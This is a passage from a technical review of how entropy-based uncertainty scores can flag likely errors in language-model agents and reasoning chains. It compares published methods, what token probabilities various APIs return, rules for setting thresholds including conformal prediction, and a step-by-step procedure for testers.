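GUT's results are only weak evidence for this selection because they concern whole answers, not steps, and because merging equivalent steps mattered more than the token scores in the best-performing version.

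The published comparison with older methods also contains a contradiction. For the model Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, mean token entropy has an AUROC of 0.29, which would mean that wrong answers usually have lower entropy than right ones. But its prediction rejection ratio, which is positive if discarding the most uncertain answers raises accuracy, is +47 on a scale where 100 is perfect, which implies the opposite. Many of the older methods show the same conflict, but GUT doesn't. A reversed sign in the calculation of their AUROCs would explain it, and the true value for mean token entropy would then be 0.71, still below GUT's 0.87 but much closer.

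Tokens can also be selected by what they refer to. *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about tables, where a small model writes the easy reasoning steps and a larger one takes over when the small model is likely to fail. In ordinary prose steps, mean token entropy was 0.14 higher for wrong steps than for right ones. In steps that look up or calculate with table entries, it was only 0.06 higher. The smaller gap doesn't by itself prove that entropy separates right and wrong table steps less well, because separation also depends on how widely the values vary. But when Ye and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 failures of an existing entropy-based router, 82.7% came from table steps.

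Their method, EcoTab, matches the text of each step against the table's headers and cell values. It averages entropy separately over the matching tokens and the rest, then converts each average into an estimated risk that the small model will fail on the next step. It combines the two risks as

risk = 1 − (1 − risk_table)(1 − risk_text),

so either one alone can trigger a switch to the larger model. Risks of 0.3 and 0.4, for example, combine to 0.58.

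With 60% of the computation that the large model needs by itself, EcoTab averaged 73.1% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for the best earlier router. The gain is modest, and it concerns the step after the one EcoTab scores. The idea might also apply to tool calls, though Ye and colleagues did not test this. An order number copied from a database result should have almost no entropy, so high entropy there would be a warning.

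A tester can also subtract the previous step's entropy, so that a step stands out only if its entropy rises. This removes differences between tasks, since an agent may be more uncertain throughout a hard one. But it adds the previous step's noise and can miss an error in the middle of an uncertain stretch. If three steps have entropies of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, only the second stands out, even if the error is in the third.

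The evidence for using changes in entropy is poor. Ma and colleagues tested a measure of entropy change, and in eight of the nine combinations its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.57, lower each time than that of plain entropy. In the ninth, it reached 0.64 and did better than plain entropy.

### A small model that scores a coding agent's steps

*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) is the most detailed work on separating reasoning from action. Its method predicts whether a coding agent's next tool call will run without an error, and it does so without access to the agent's own probabilities.

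Their method reverses speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a large model. Normally a small "draft" model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Here the large model writes the step first, and the draft model then processes the finished text in a single pass. At each token, the draft model's distribution supplies three signals:

- the surprisal of the token the agent wrote
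- the gap in log-probability between the draft model's favorite token and the one the agent wrote
- the entropy of the draft model's distribution

All three describe the draft model's uncertainty, not the agent's. They are useful only to the extent that the draft model's predictions match the agent's, so Grotov and Malykh trained it on the agent's past runs. The agent was Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, and the draft model was Qwen3-4B, more than a hundred times smaller.

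They then plotted the draft model's entropy along 500 runs, half with successful actions and half with failing ones. Entropy was high while the agent reasoned and dropped sharply when it began to write the tool call. Failing actions had higher entropy than successful ones in the reasoning, but lower entropy in the call. These differences partly cancel in an average over the whole step. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a tester who flags calls with high entropy would tend to flag the successful ones.

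Grotov and Malykh therefore summarize each of the three signals separately for the reasoning and action phases, using eight statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the average over the last 10% of tokens. This gives 48 numbers, and the lengths of the two phases bring the total to 50. The numbers cover the current step and the two before it. A logistic regression, trained on about 327,000 labeled calls from 10,000 runs, combines them into one score.

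The results below are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that Grotov and Malykh did not use for training.

| Score | What it needs from the agent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the agent | Text | 0.57 |
| Draft model without training | Text | 0.61 |
| Mean log-probability of the whole run | Token probabilities | 0.65 |
| Mean log-probability of the final block | Token probabilities | 0.68 |
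| Trained draft model, phases pooled | Text | 0.71 |
| Trained draft model, phases separate | Text | 0.76–0.77 |
| Trained classifier on the agent's own probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.82 |

Separating the phases added about five points, and training the draft model added about fifteen. The classifier in the last row did best even though it pools the phases, so the agent's own probabilities are more informative than a small model's approximation of them. Simple averages of the agent's probabilities did worse than the trained draft model, but the comparison is uneven because the averages involved no training on labeled failures.

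Grotov and Malykh used the score to block calls that it predicted would fail and prompt the agent to plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, this reduced the share of failed calls from 21% to 15% and cut token use by 14%. On DA-Code, a set of data-analysis tasks, it reduced the share of failed calls from 14% to 6% and cut token use by 19%.

However, the agent did not solve more tasks. Its success rate went from 49% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified and from 64% to 63% on DA-Code. These are single runs, and the five-point drop on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks could be due to chance, but neither result suggests an improvement.

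The error rates also show how well the score would work for a tester. On SWE-bench Verified, the gate caught 72% of failing calls and blocked 14% of working ones. Out of 100 calls, it would flag about 15 of the 21 failures and 11 of the 79 working calls, so a tester would read about 26 calls to find 15 failures. On DA-Code, it would flag about 10 failures and 14 working calls per 100, so more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

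A "failure" here means only that the call returned an error code. An agent that runs a test to reproduce a bug may get an error code because the test worked as intended. But if Mei's agent returns the bottle without waiting for her approval, the call returns no error code and isn't counted as a failure.

The draft model can also score closed models. Token probabilities are not available for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For this model, a draft model trained on Claude's own runs had an AUROC of 0.76, and one trained only on Qwen's runs reached 0.69, against 0.60 without training. Half of the method's statistics come from the agent's reasoning, so the method needs that reasoning as text, which is hidden in many newer closed models.

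### Which models return token probabilities

A tester can run an open-weight model locally and record the full probability distribution at every token, in both the reasoning and the action, whereas closed models return much less of this information.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main programming interface, lists an option to return log-probabilities ("logprobs") with the text of a message. For each token, the reply contains the log-probabilities of that token and of up to 20 of the most likely alternatives. A developer in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that requesting 20 alternatives works on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that does not reason before answering.

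The option to return log-probabilities covers message text, but the reference lists none for file searches or computer actions such as clicks, which is a problem for agents. A tester can get around this by having the agent write its action as ordinary text for a program to parse and execute, although the agent may behave a little differently in that format.

Testers can't compute entropy from the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, which gives testers neither the text nor the probabilities. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not offered log-probabilities at all for its reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview, in 2024.

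Support for token probabilities is less clear-cut in more recent models, because developers can switch their reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from spring 2026, one developer reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Several of these tests had reasoning turned off. Support evidently changes within weeks, so a tester should send a trial request before planning around it.

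OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" among the settings for reasoning effort, with "medium" as the default, but doesn't mention log-probabilities. Even if turning reasoning off makes log-probabilities available, the tester would be measuring a different agent from the one users will get.

The evidence for Google's models is older and narrower. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reply confirmed that Google did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The thread doesn't show whether Google's native interface returns them.

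The scores a tester can compute depend on which model outputs are available. The probability of each chosen token is enough to compute perplexity and sequence probability, but any entropy also requires the probabilities of the alternative tokens. If only the text is available, the tester has to use a draft model or repeated sampling.

### Truncated lists and temperature

Twenty alternatives are a small part of a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries, so Correa and de Matos rescale the probabilities they receive to sum to one before computing the entropy. The result can't exceed the true entropy. With k alternatives, it also can't exceed ln k, which is 1.61 nats for five and 3.00 for twenty.

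The size of the drop depends on which probabilities are missing. Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 is spread evenly over 1,000 others. The true entropy is 2.12 nats, but rescaling the top five to sum to 1 gives 1.23. Treating the missing 0.10 as a single "other" option gives 1.43, which is closer but still too low.

If the top five tokens hold 99.9% of the probability, leaving out the rest usually causes a negligible error in the entropy. Truncation therefore has little effect when an agent is choosing between two or three tools, and the most effect in open-ended reasoning, where many continuations are plausible. It reduces the measured difference between moderately and highly uncertain passages, which can change the order in which a tester reads them.

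Perplexity can be calculated without the alternatives, but it depends on an accurate probability for the chosen token. The post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI masks this probability when the sampler picks a token from outside the top 20. OpenAI has not confirmed this in its reference. If the claim is true, perplexity is least reliable when the agent makes its most unusual choices.

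Temperature directly changes the measured entropy if the software records probabilities after applying it. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1 have an entropy of 0.325 nats, which falls to 0.066 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.562 at 2. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the entropy would always be zero. Temperature doesn't directly change probabilities recorded before it is applied, so a tester who runs a model locally should check which kind the software returns.

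Temperature also has an indirect effect that recording the earlier probabilities doesn't remove. It changes which tokens the agent writes, and every later distribution depends on those tokens. At a high temperature, the agent writes unusual text more often, and the next token may be harder to predict after such text. The same agent can therefore have higher entropy in later steps even when entropy is measured the same way.

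Keeping the temperature fixed between runs solves this where the provider allows it. GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to LiteLLM, which makes software that connects to many providers' models.

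## Setting the threshold that separates confident from uncertain steps

To flag uncertain steps, a tester picks a threshold and marks every step that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong steps, but it also marks more sound ones. Each type of score needs its own threshold. A threshold of 0.5 nats may suit candidate entropy, but it would not flag the 20-token tool call in the previous section, whose mean token entropy was only 0.06 nats.

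### A fixed cut-off

The simplest rule applies the same entropy threshold to every step of every run. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule to decide where a model should try alternatives while solving maths and finance problems. A program computes token entropy, in bits, at every position. It then returns to the first position above the threshold and generates four continuations instead of one. A second model, trained to grade reasoning steps, picks which continuations to keep.

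Li and colleagues write that the best cut-off depends on the model and the task, and that users must tune it on held-out problems. They tested nine cut-offs, from zero (branch at every step) to infinity (never branch), on six small models. They report a broad "safe zone" in which moving the cut-off by 0.5 to 1 bit usually changes accuracy by only one to three points, and they conclude that the right value depends mostly on the model family.

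The results only partly support this. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored between 82.7% and 84.9% for all cut-offs from 1.5 to 4 bits. At 0.5 bits it scored 69.0%, 13 points worse than branching at every step. For the smallest Llama model, the best cut-off depended heavily on the task. A cut-off of 4 bits gave the model's best result on a finance exam and its worst on MATH-500.

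A cut-off that works on one set of tasks can also fail on another. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an older branching method called DTS with its published cut-off of 2.5, which its developers had validated only on AIME, a maths competition. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DTS raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 13% to 27% but lowered it on MATH-500 from 79% to 58%. Zhu and colleagues also capped the number of branches, so the cut-off may not be the only cause of the drop.

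A tester who uses a fixed cut-off has to tune it on held-out tasks of the same kind, run with the same agent, and tune it again after changing the model, prompt or temperature. With a fixed cut-off, a flag means the same thing in every run, so a rise in the number of flags between two versions of an agent is informative. However, the tester can't know in advance how many flagged steps there will be to read.

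### A review budget

A tester can also choose the threshold based on how many steps they have time to read. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for an agent with two models. A small, cheap model acts by default, and a large one takes over any step where the small model's uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

To set the threshold, the small model was run by itself on 100 calibration tasks, and its uncertainty was recorded at every step. A step is flagged if its uncertainty exceeds the threshold, which was chosen from the recorded values to bring the number of flags per run as close as possible to a target of K = 5. The 100 runs had 2,411 steps, or about 24 each, so five flags per run means flagging about 21% of steps. The threshold therefore lies near the 79th percentile of the recorded values.

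The tester can set the threshold so that it produces about K flags per run. This rule needs no labels and works with any score. The tester chooses a number of flags instead of a number of nats, so the score's units don't matter. But the rule produces about K flags per run however good the agent is. If a new version makes half as many mistakes and the tester recalibrates, more of the flags are false alarms.

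The average number of flags can miss its target once flags change what happens in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues calibrated the threshold on runs in which the small model made every decision. In real use, the large model takes over some steps, so the run continues from a different state and the small model's later uncertainty values no longer follow the calibration distribution. The researchers describe the effect as not severe and propose a warm-up run with the large model switched on, adjusting the threshold until the average matches the target.

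A tester who only records flags and reads them afterwards avoids this drift, because the flags don't affect the run. The drift returns if the agent stops to ask for help at flagged steps, or if the developers change its prompt in response to the flags.

The target is also only an average. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the large model took over mostly toward the end of runs. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes less certain as it gets further into a failing run. An average of five flags per run could therefore mean none in most runs and twenty in a few, many of them well after the original mistake. A tester can cap the flags in each run, but would then spend some reading time on runs where nothing went wrong.

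Scores based on counting can make the budget hard to hit because they take few distinct values. If a tester samples each step five times and groups the results, the entropy can only be 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 or 1.61 nats. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 unflags every step whose samples split three-one-one. Taking ten samples allows many more values. A second score, such as the maximum token entropy of the action, can also break ties.

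### A spike within the run

Some tasks make an agent uncertain throughout, so using the same threshold for every run flags nearly every step in a hard run and none in an easy one. GUARD, Zhu and colleagues' method, instead compares each step with the earlier part of the same run. When the model starts a new reasoning step, GUARD measures the entropy of the step's first token and flags the step if that entropy exceeds the 90th percentile of all token entropies so far. For a flagged step, it tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest mean token entropy.

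The quantile rule requires no calibration runs or labels and adjusts automatically to models whose entropies are high or low overall, but someone still has to choose the quantile. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 58.0% for a quantile of 0.85, 59.8% for 0.90 and 54.8% for 0.95. Zhu and colleagues call this stable, although on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, raising the quantile from 0.90 to 0.95 reduced the number of correct answers from 18 to 11.

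With a quantile of 0.9, the trigger may fire at much more than 10% of steps, because the history contains every token but the trigger checks only the first token of each step. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain. If nine in ten have an entropy below 0.05 nats, the trigger fires at any step whose first token is above 0.05, and first tokens are often where the text could go several ways.

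The comparison is weakest at the start of a run, when there is little history. This is a serious limitation because Zhu and colleagues found that most reasoning errors begin early. A run that is uncertain throughout also has a high baseline, so a bad step can go unflagged. In a very confident run, a trivial rise in entropy can set off the trigger.

For an agent with tools, the first token of a step is often the wrong place to measure entropy, because the agent may not choose a tool until much later in the step. A tester could apply the same method at the tool name, comparing its entropy with the entropy at earlier tool names in the run. After only a few calls, though, the 0.9 quantile is close to the highest value so far, so the trigger will rarely fire.

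### A cut-off for each type of action

Actions differ in how many reasonable forms they can take. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that mainly write search engine queries or visit pages from a list of results. They could not compute the entropy over actions exactly, so they scored each action by the average surprisal of its tokens instead.

Search actions were less certain than visits. Reasoning before acting narrowed the gap by making searches much more predictable and visits only slightly more so. Zhong and colleagues explain that many different queries can serve the same purpose, whereas a visit is a choice from a short list of results.

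With a single threshold, most flags would fall on searches, whether or not those searches were wrong. Suppose an agent's searches usually score between 0.30 and 0.80 and its visits between 0.05 and 0.20. A visit that scores 0.28 is well above the usual range for visits and worth reading, but it scores lower than nearly every search. Mei's agent would have the same problem because its messages to her can take many forms, while an order lookup can take only one.

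The remedy is to rank each step among steps of its own type and flag, for example, the top 10% of searches and the top 10% of visits. Zhong and colleagues instead apply a threshold to a different score, the log-odds that a large model answers "yes" when asked whether the run is making progress. They set it so that the large model intervenes at about 20% of steps, which is again a budget rule.

Setting a separate cut-off for each action type requires enough steps of each type. If an agent transferred a customer to a human only ten times in all the calibration runs, the top 10% of transfers is a single step, so it makes sense to pool rare actions. Flagging the same share of every type can also waste reading time. If searches are wrong more often than visits, they should get more of the flags, but finding that out requires labeled steps.

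### Fitting a cut-off to labeled steps

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to set entropy thresholds for web agents. It averages token entropy over each whole step, including both the reasoning and the action. When that average is high, a second model reads the history and gives the agent advice drawn from past mistakes.

They had the agent attempt 170 training questions five times each and paired failed runs with successful ones. A larger model compared each pair and labeled the steps of the failed run as right or wrong. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the entropy H of a step into a probability that it is wrong:

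P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wH + b)).

The threshold is the entropy at which this probability equals one half, θ = −b/w. Because a fit to limited data is unstable, the fit was repeated on 1,000 random resamples of the steps to find the range containing the middle 95% of thresholds. The agent never gets advice when the entropy is below this range and always gets it when the entropy is above. Within the range, the chance of advice rises linearly from 0 to 1.

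Steps that give a final answer have their own range, separate from the steps leading up to it.

| Type of step | Range for Qwen3-8B | Range for Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps | 0.314–0.413 | 0.877–1.384 |
| Answer steps | 0.225–0.257 | 0.714–0.820 |

For the 8B model, a step with an entropy of 0.30 always triggers advice if it gives the final answer and never does if it comes earlier. An earlier step with an entropy of 0.35 triggers advice 36% of the time. The ranges for the two models are far apart, even though both models belong to the Qwen3 family. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that the family largely determines the threshold. However, they measured the entropy of single tokens and tested no Qwen3 model above 8B.

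Entropy separated right from wrong steps only weakly for the 8B model, with an AUROC of 0.62 for earlier steps and 0.72 for answer steps. The labels may affect these figures, because Zhang and colleagues counted every step of a successful run as right, including any mistakes the agent recovered from.

A cut-off at an error probability of one half also depends on how common errors are. If wrong steps become half as common relative to right ones, the odds of an error halve at every entropy and θ rises by (ln 2)/w. With a steep curve (w = 10 per nat), θ rises by 0.07 nats. With a shallow curve (w = 2), which a weak signal produces, θ rises by 0.35 nats, enough to remove most flags. One half is also arbitrary for a tester. If reading a step takes two minutes and missing an error wastes an hour, a step is worth reading once its probability of being wrong exceeds about 3%.

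Advice raised the 8B agent's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 32.2% to 41.5%, but this doesn't show that entropy picked the right moments to give it. On GAIA, one of the four, giving advice at every second step reached 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for the entropy trigger, though it took 330 seconds per question instead of 128. The entropy trigger was slightly ahead on another benchmark, xbench. Comparing the entropy trigger with one that fires equally often but at random would test the timing better.

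The same thresholds fired at 32% of checks on GAIA and 58% on xbench. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sensible response to harder questions. They may well be right, but a tester would have to plan for nearly twice as much reading per step on xbench.

Two details of ExpSeek suit a live agent better than a test log, and both are easy to leave out. It never gives advice at two steps in a row, which would hide the second of two consecutive errors from a tester. It also chooses randomly inside the range, so the same log could produce different flags each time.

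### Conformal prediction

Under certain conditions, conformal prediction can limit how many errors go unflagged, which none of these rules does. Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction in KnowNo to set a cut-off on the probabilities of the lettered options for a robot's next step.

The calibration set contains 400 scenarios like the ones the robot would meet, each labeled with the correct option. A scenario's calibration score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model gave that option a low probability. For N scenarios and a tolerated error rate ε, the method sorts the scores from low to high and sets q to the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

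With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, the position is 341. If the 341st score is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.20. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person and asks which is right.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, the correct option passes the threshold at least 85% of the time. This is because the new scenario's score is equally likely to take any rank among all 401. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or 85.04%, and in that case the correct option passes. As long as the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the robot then succeeds at least 85% of the time.

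This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gets a lower threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, Ren and colleagues reached the same target with GPT-3.5 as with Google's PaLM 2, but the robot needed help in 86% of trials with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, so some sets give a lower figure. To be 99% sure of getting at least 85% from their particular set, Ren and colleagues calibrated to a stricter target. With 400 scenarios, that target is about 89%.

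#### Where it disagrees with entropy

Conformal prediction can flag one step and not another, even when the flagged step has lower entropy. Suppose it keeps only candidates with a probability of at least 0.20 and flags a step when more than one remains. If the agent gives the return a probability of 0.70 and five other candidates 0.06 each, the entropy is 1.09 nats, but only the return remains, so the step isn't flagged. If the agent gives the return 0.52 and the exchange 0.48, the entropy is lower, at 0.69 nats, but both remain, so the step is flagged.

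An entropy threshold of 0.8 nats would do the opposite in both cases. Several unlikely options together add a lot to entropy, even when none is nearly as likely as the top option. Normalizing by the number of options happens to restore the conformal order here (0.61 against 1.00), but the result then depends again on how the tester builds the list.

A step is flagged when more than one option reaches the cut, which happens exactly when the second most likely option does. A tester who also wants to rank steps can therefore sort them by the probability of that second option. A step also needs a flag if no option reaches the cut, which can happen when the cut is high, or if the only one that does is "an option not listed here".

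#### Runs with many steps

The rank argument fails for the steps of a single run, because each step depends on those before it. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole run as one example and scoring it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. If the correct options in a three-step run had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the run's score is 0.3. Calibration then works as before, and the resulting threshold applies at every step. If a run's score is above the threshold, the correct option is kept at every step.

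Using the lowest of many values to set the threshold flags more steps, because that value is usually low and pulls the threshold down. In a task where a robot arm sorted three toy food items, Ren and colleagues aimed for 75% success and got 74%, compared with 38% without help. But the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

The guarantee assumes that a person corrects the agent as it works. In a test where nobody intervenes, a weaker version still holds if each step has one correct option and the agent always takes the option it rates most likely. Up to the first mistake, the run is the same as one with correct help. If the correct option survives at that step, the wrong option that the agent rated higher must survive too, so the step is flagged. The first mistake therefore goes unflagged in at most a fraction ε of runs. After that mistake, the agent is in situations that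 the calibration runs didn't cover, and the guarantee no longer applies.

That share is of all runs, including those without a mistake. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its runs and ε is 0.15, the guarantee would hold even if every mistake went unflagged. The guarantee is useful only if ε is well below the share of runs with a mistake, and a smaller ε requires more calibration runs and produces more flags. Labeling is also slow. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step examples and four hours to label 400 longer ones.

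A tester can use the same rank argument to limit false alarms from an entropy threshold. The tester collects 99 steps that a reviewer has judged correct, each from a different run, and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of their entropies. A new correct step from the same source will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. The 5% limit doesn't show how many wrong steps the threshold catches.

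### Base rates and false alarms

The share of flagged steps that are actually wrong depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of wrong steps and 20% of right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 steps at two error rates. The higher rate, 35.5%, comes from Piatrashyn and colleagues, who used GPT-5.2 to label 2,411 ALFWorld steps as right or wrong and counted going in circles as an error.

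| | 5% of steps wrong | 35.5% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 30 of 50 | 213 of 355 |
| Right steps flagged | 190 of 950 | 129 of 645 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 14% | 62% |
| Share of unflagged steps that are wrong | 3% | 22% |

The AUROC would be the same in both columns if right steps had the same entropy distribution in each, and wrong steps did too. But with a good agent, about six flags in seven are false alarms. With a poor agent, most flags mark wrong steps, but more than a fifth of the unflagged steps are also wrong, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a step is right.

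The share of flags that are real errors should therefore be compared with the error rate, which is the share random flags would find. By that measure, the threshold is more useful for the good agent, where it raises the share from 5% to 14%, a factor of 2.7. For the poor agent, the share rises from 35.5% to 62%, a factor of 1.8.

False alarms also add up over a run. If a threshold flags 5% of correct steps and the alarms are independent, a flawless 30-step run has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of getting at least one flag. In practice alarms probably cluster, since an agent that is uncertain at one step of a hard task is often uncertain at the next. Fewer flawless runs would then be flagged, but each flagged run would have more flags on average.

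A single flag is therefore poor evidence that a run went wrong. For 90% of flawless 30-step runs to have no flags, again assuming independence, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be 0.35%. Setting such a threshold by the rank argument requires at least 285 correct steps from separate runs, and a threshold that high would probably miss most errors. Flags are more useful for deciding what to read first.

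### A procedure for a test run

The procedure below is for a tester who reads the log after the run. It combines a budget, a separate cut-off for each type of action, and a check against labels.

1. **Fix the agent.** Keep the model version, prompt, tools and temperature the same throughout. Set aside some tasks for calibration and don't reuse them later.
2. **Log every step.** Save the text, the type of action, the tool's result and the state of the environment. If the model returns token probabilities, store them separately for the reasoning and the action, and note whether the software records them before or after applying the temperature.
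3. **Choose one score.** Write down whether it is an entropy over tokens, candidate steps or answers, and whether it is in nats or bits. Compute it in the same way for every step.
4. **Group the steps by type of action.** Pool types that occur only a few times. Within each group, convert the scores to percentiles.
5. **Set the budget.** Divide the available reading time by the time it takes to read a step, and choose the percentile that gives this number of flags on the calibration runs.
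6. **Label a sample.** Pick flagged and unflagged steps at random, mix them, and have someone judge them without seeing the scores. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steps have flags, and the reviewer finds 30 errors in 100 flagged steps and 5 in 100 unflagged ones. That suggests 60 errors among all the flagged steps and 40 among the other 800, so the threshold catches about 60% of errors and flags about 16% of right steps. The catch rate is rough. With a sample of 100, the true error rate among unflagged steps could easily be 2% or 11%, which would put the catch rate anywhere between about 40% and 80%.
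7. **Compare with random flags.** Draw the same number of steps at random, with the same mix of action types and from similar points in the runs, and label a sample of them too. Matching the position matters because entropy flags may cluster late in failing runs, where errors are common anyway. If the entropy flags don't contain clearly more errors than the random ones, try a different score.
8. **Adjust, then freeze.** Use the labels to move flags toward the types of action where they find the most errors. Then fix the cut-offs and check them on newly labeled steps, since the first sample will make them look better than they are.
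9. **Rank the flagged steps.** Apply the cut-offs to the test runs and sort the flagged steps by percentile within their type. In a run that failed, start with the earliest flag, because later ones may be consequences of the same mistake.
10. **Read down the list until the time runs out.** Record whether each flag was a real error, and add a few unflagged steps to keep the estimate of missed errors up to date. Return to step 5 whenever the model, the prompt, the tools or the kind of task changes.

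## Does entropy find errors in chains of reasoning?

Flagging steps with high entropy is useful only if those steps are wrong more often than others. This is easiest to check in chains of reasoning without tools, because nothing outside the text affects them and most studies use maths problems with known answers. Some studies measure token entropy and check whether individual steps are correct. Others measure answer entropy and check only whether the final answer is correct, which is easier to grade but doesn't show where the mistake is.

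### Do spikes in token entropy fall on mistakes?

Li and colleagues, who developed entropy-gated branching, examined 50 places where a model's token entropy spiked during a solution. In 39 of them (78%), the spike led to a flawed reasoning step.

The count covers only spikes, so it doesn't show whether errors are more common there than at other positions. If 20% of positions without a spike also led to flawed steps, a spike would make an error about four times as likely, but if 70% did, a spike would barely raise the chance of an error. A high error rate everywhere is plausible for a weak model such as Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model in the study, which solved only 22% of MATH-500 without branching. The count also leaves out errors that occurred without a spike, so it doesn't show how many a tester would miss if they checked only the spikes.

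The branching results are better evidence, though indirect. Ordinary beam search tries several continuations at every step and keeps those that a grader model rates highest. The entropy-gated version does this only where entropy exceeds the threshold. Across six models and five benchmarks, it was more accurate than beam search in 20 of 30 combinations, less accurate in eight and equal in two. If useful alternatives were spread evenly along the chain, skipping the low-entropy steps should have reduced accuracy. However, a better continuation can exist even where the original step was sound. The gated version also starts its branches at the uncertain token instead of at the start of the step, which may explain part of its advantage.

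Zhu and colleagues labeled low-entropy steps as well as high-entropy ones. They took chains that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for two maths competitions, AMC and AIME, and split them at blank lines. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid given the ones before it, and people checked the quality of its judgments. A failure begins where an invalid segment follows a valid one. This labeling is useful for testing whether entropy finds errors, because later segments that follow logically from a mistake still count as valid.

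Mean token entropy jumped where failures began, and it was higher in invalid segments than in valid ones (p < 0.001). The low p-value is evidence that the averages differ, but not that an entropy threshold can separate valid from invalid segments. With enough segments, a difference in averages can be statistically significant even if the two groups overlap almost completely.

More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the chain. This is partly because wrong chains ran much longer than right ones, as the model kept building on its mistake. An error at segment 15 is halfway through a chain of 30 segments, but if the model continues to segment 90, the same error falls in the first 17%. Reading the first third of each failed chain would still find most of these errors without any computation, so entropy is useful only if it does better than that.

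Ma and colleagues measured how well token entropy ranks right and wrong steps. Their AUROCs fall as the problems get harder.

| Model | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH-500 (competition) | MinervaMATH (undergraduate or Olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a tester will usually want one with few false alarms. Ma and colleagues also report how many wrong steps go unflagged when the threshold lets 95% of right steps pass. At that threshold, entropy caught 1% to 22% of wrong steps, depending on the model and the problems. In two of the nine combinations, it did worse than flagging 5% of steps at random, which would catch 5% of the wrong ones.

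The labels may make entropy look worse at finding errors than it is. They come from a grader model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. If the grader makes more errors on Olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, that would explain part of the decline. In the nine combinations, steps that the grader was unsure about also count as wrong.

Ma and colleagues tried to improve the scores by adding the confidence of later steps to each step's own confidence. This raised the AUROC of entropy in six of the nine combinations. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on MinervaMATH, from 0.53 to 0.65. For Mistral on GSM8K, however, the AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

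The gains may partly reflect chain length. The method rescales the scores in each chain to sum to one, so the average step scores 0.25 in a four-step chain but 0.10 in a ten-step chain. This makes steps in long chains look more suspicious. If long chains contain more errors, this alone raises AUROC, but it doesn't help a tester find the bad step within a chain.

### When a fall in answer entropy means progress

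Answer entropy falls as a model settles on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues state the condition under which falling entropy tracks correctness. Let δ be the drop in answer entropy over one step, and let

Δ = ln(p_after / p_before)

be the change in the log-probability of the right answer. The assumption is that Δ is positive on average over all steps with δ > 0. In other words, when the model becomes more certain, the right answer must on average become more likely.

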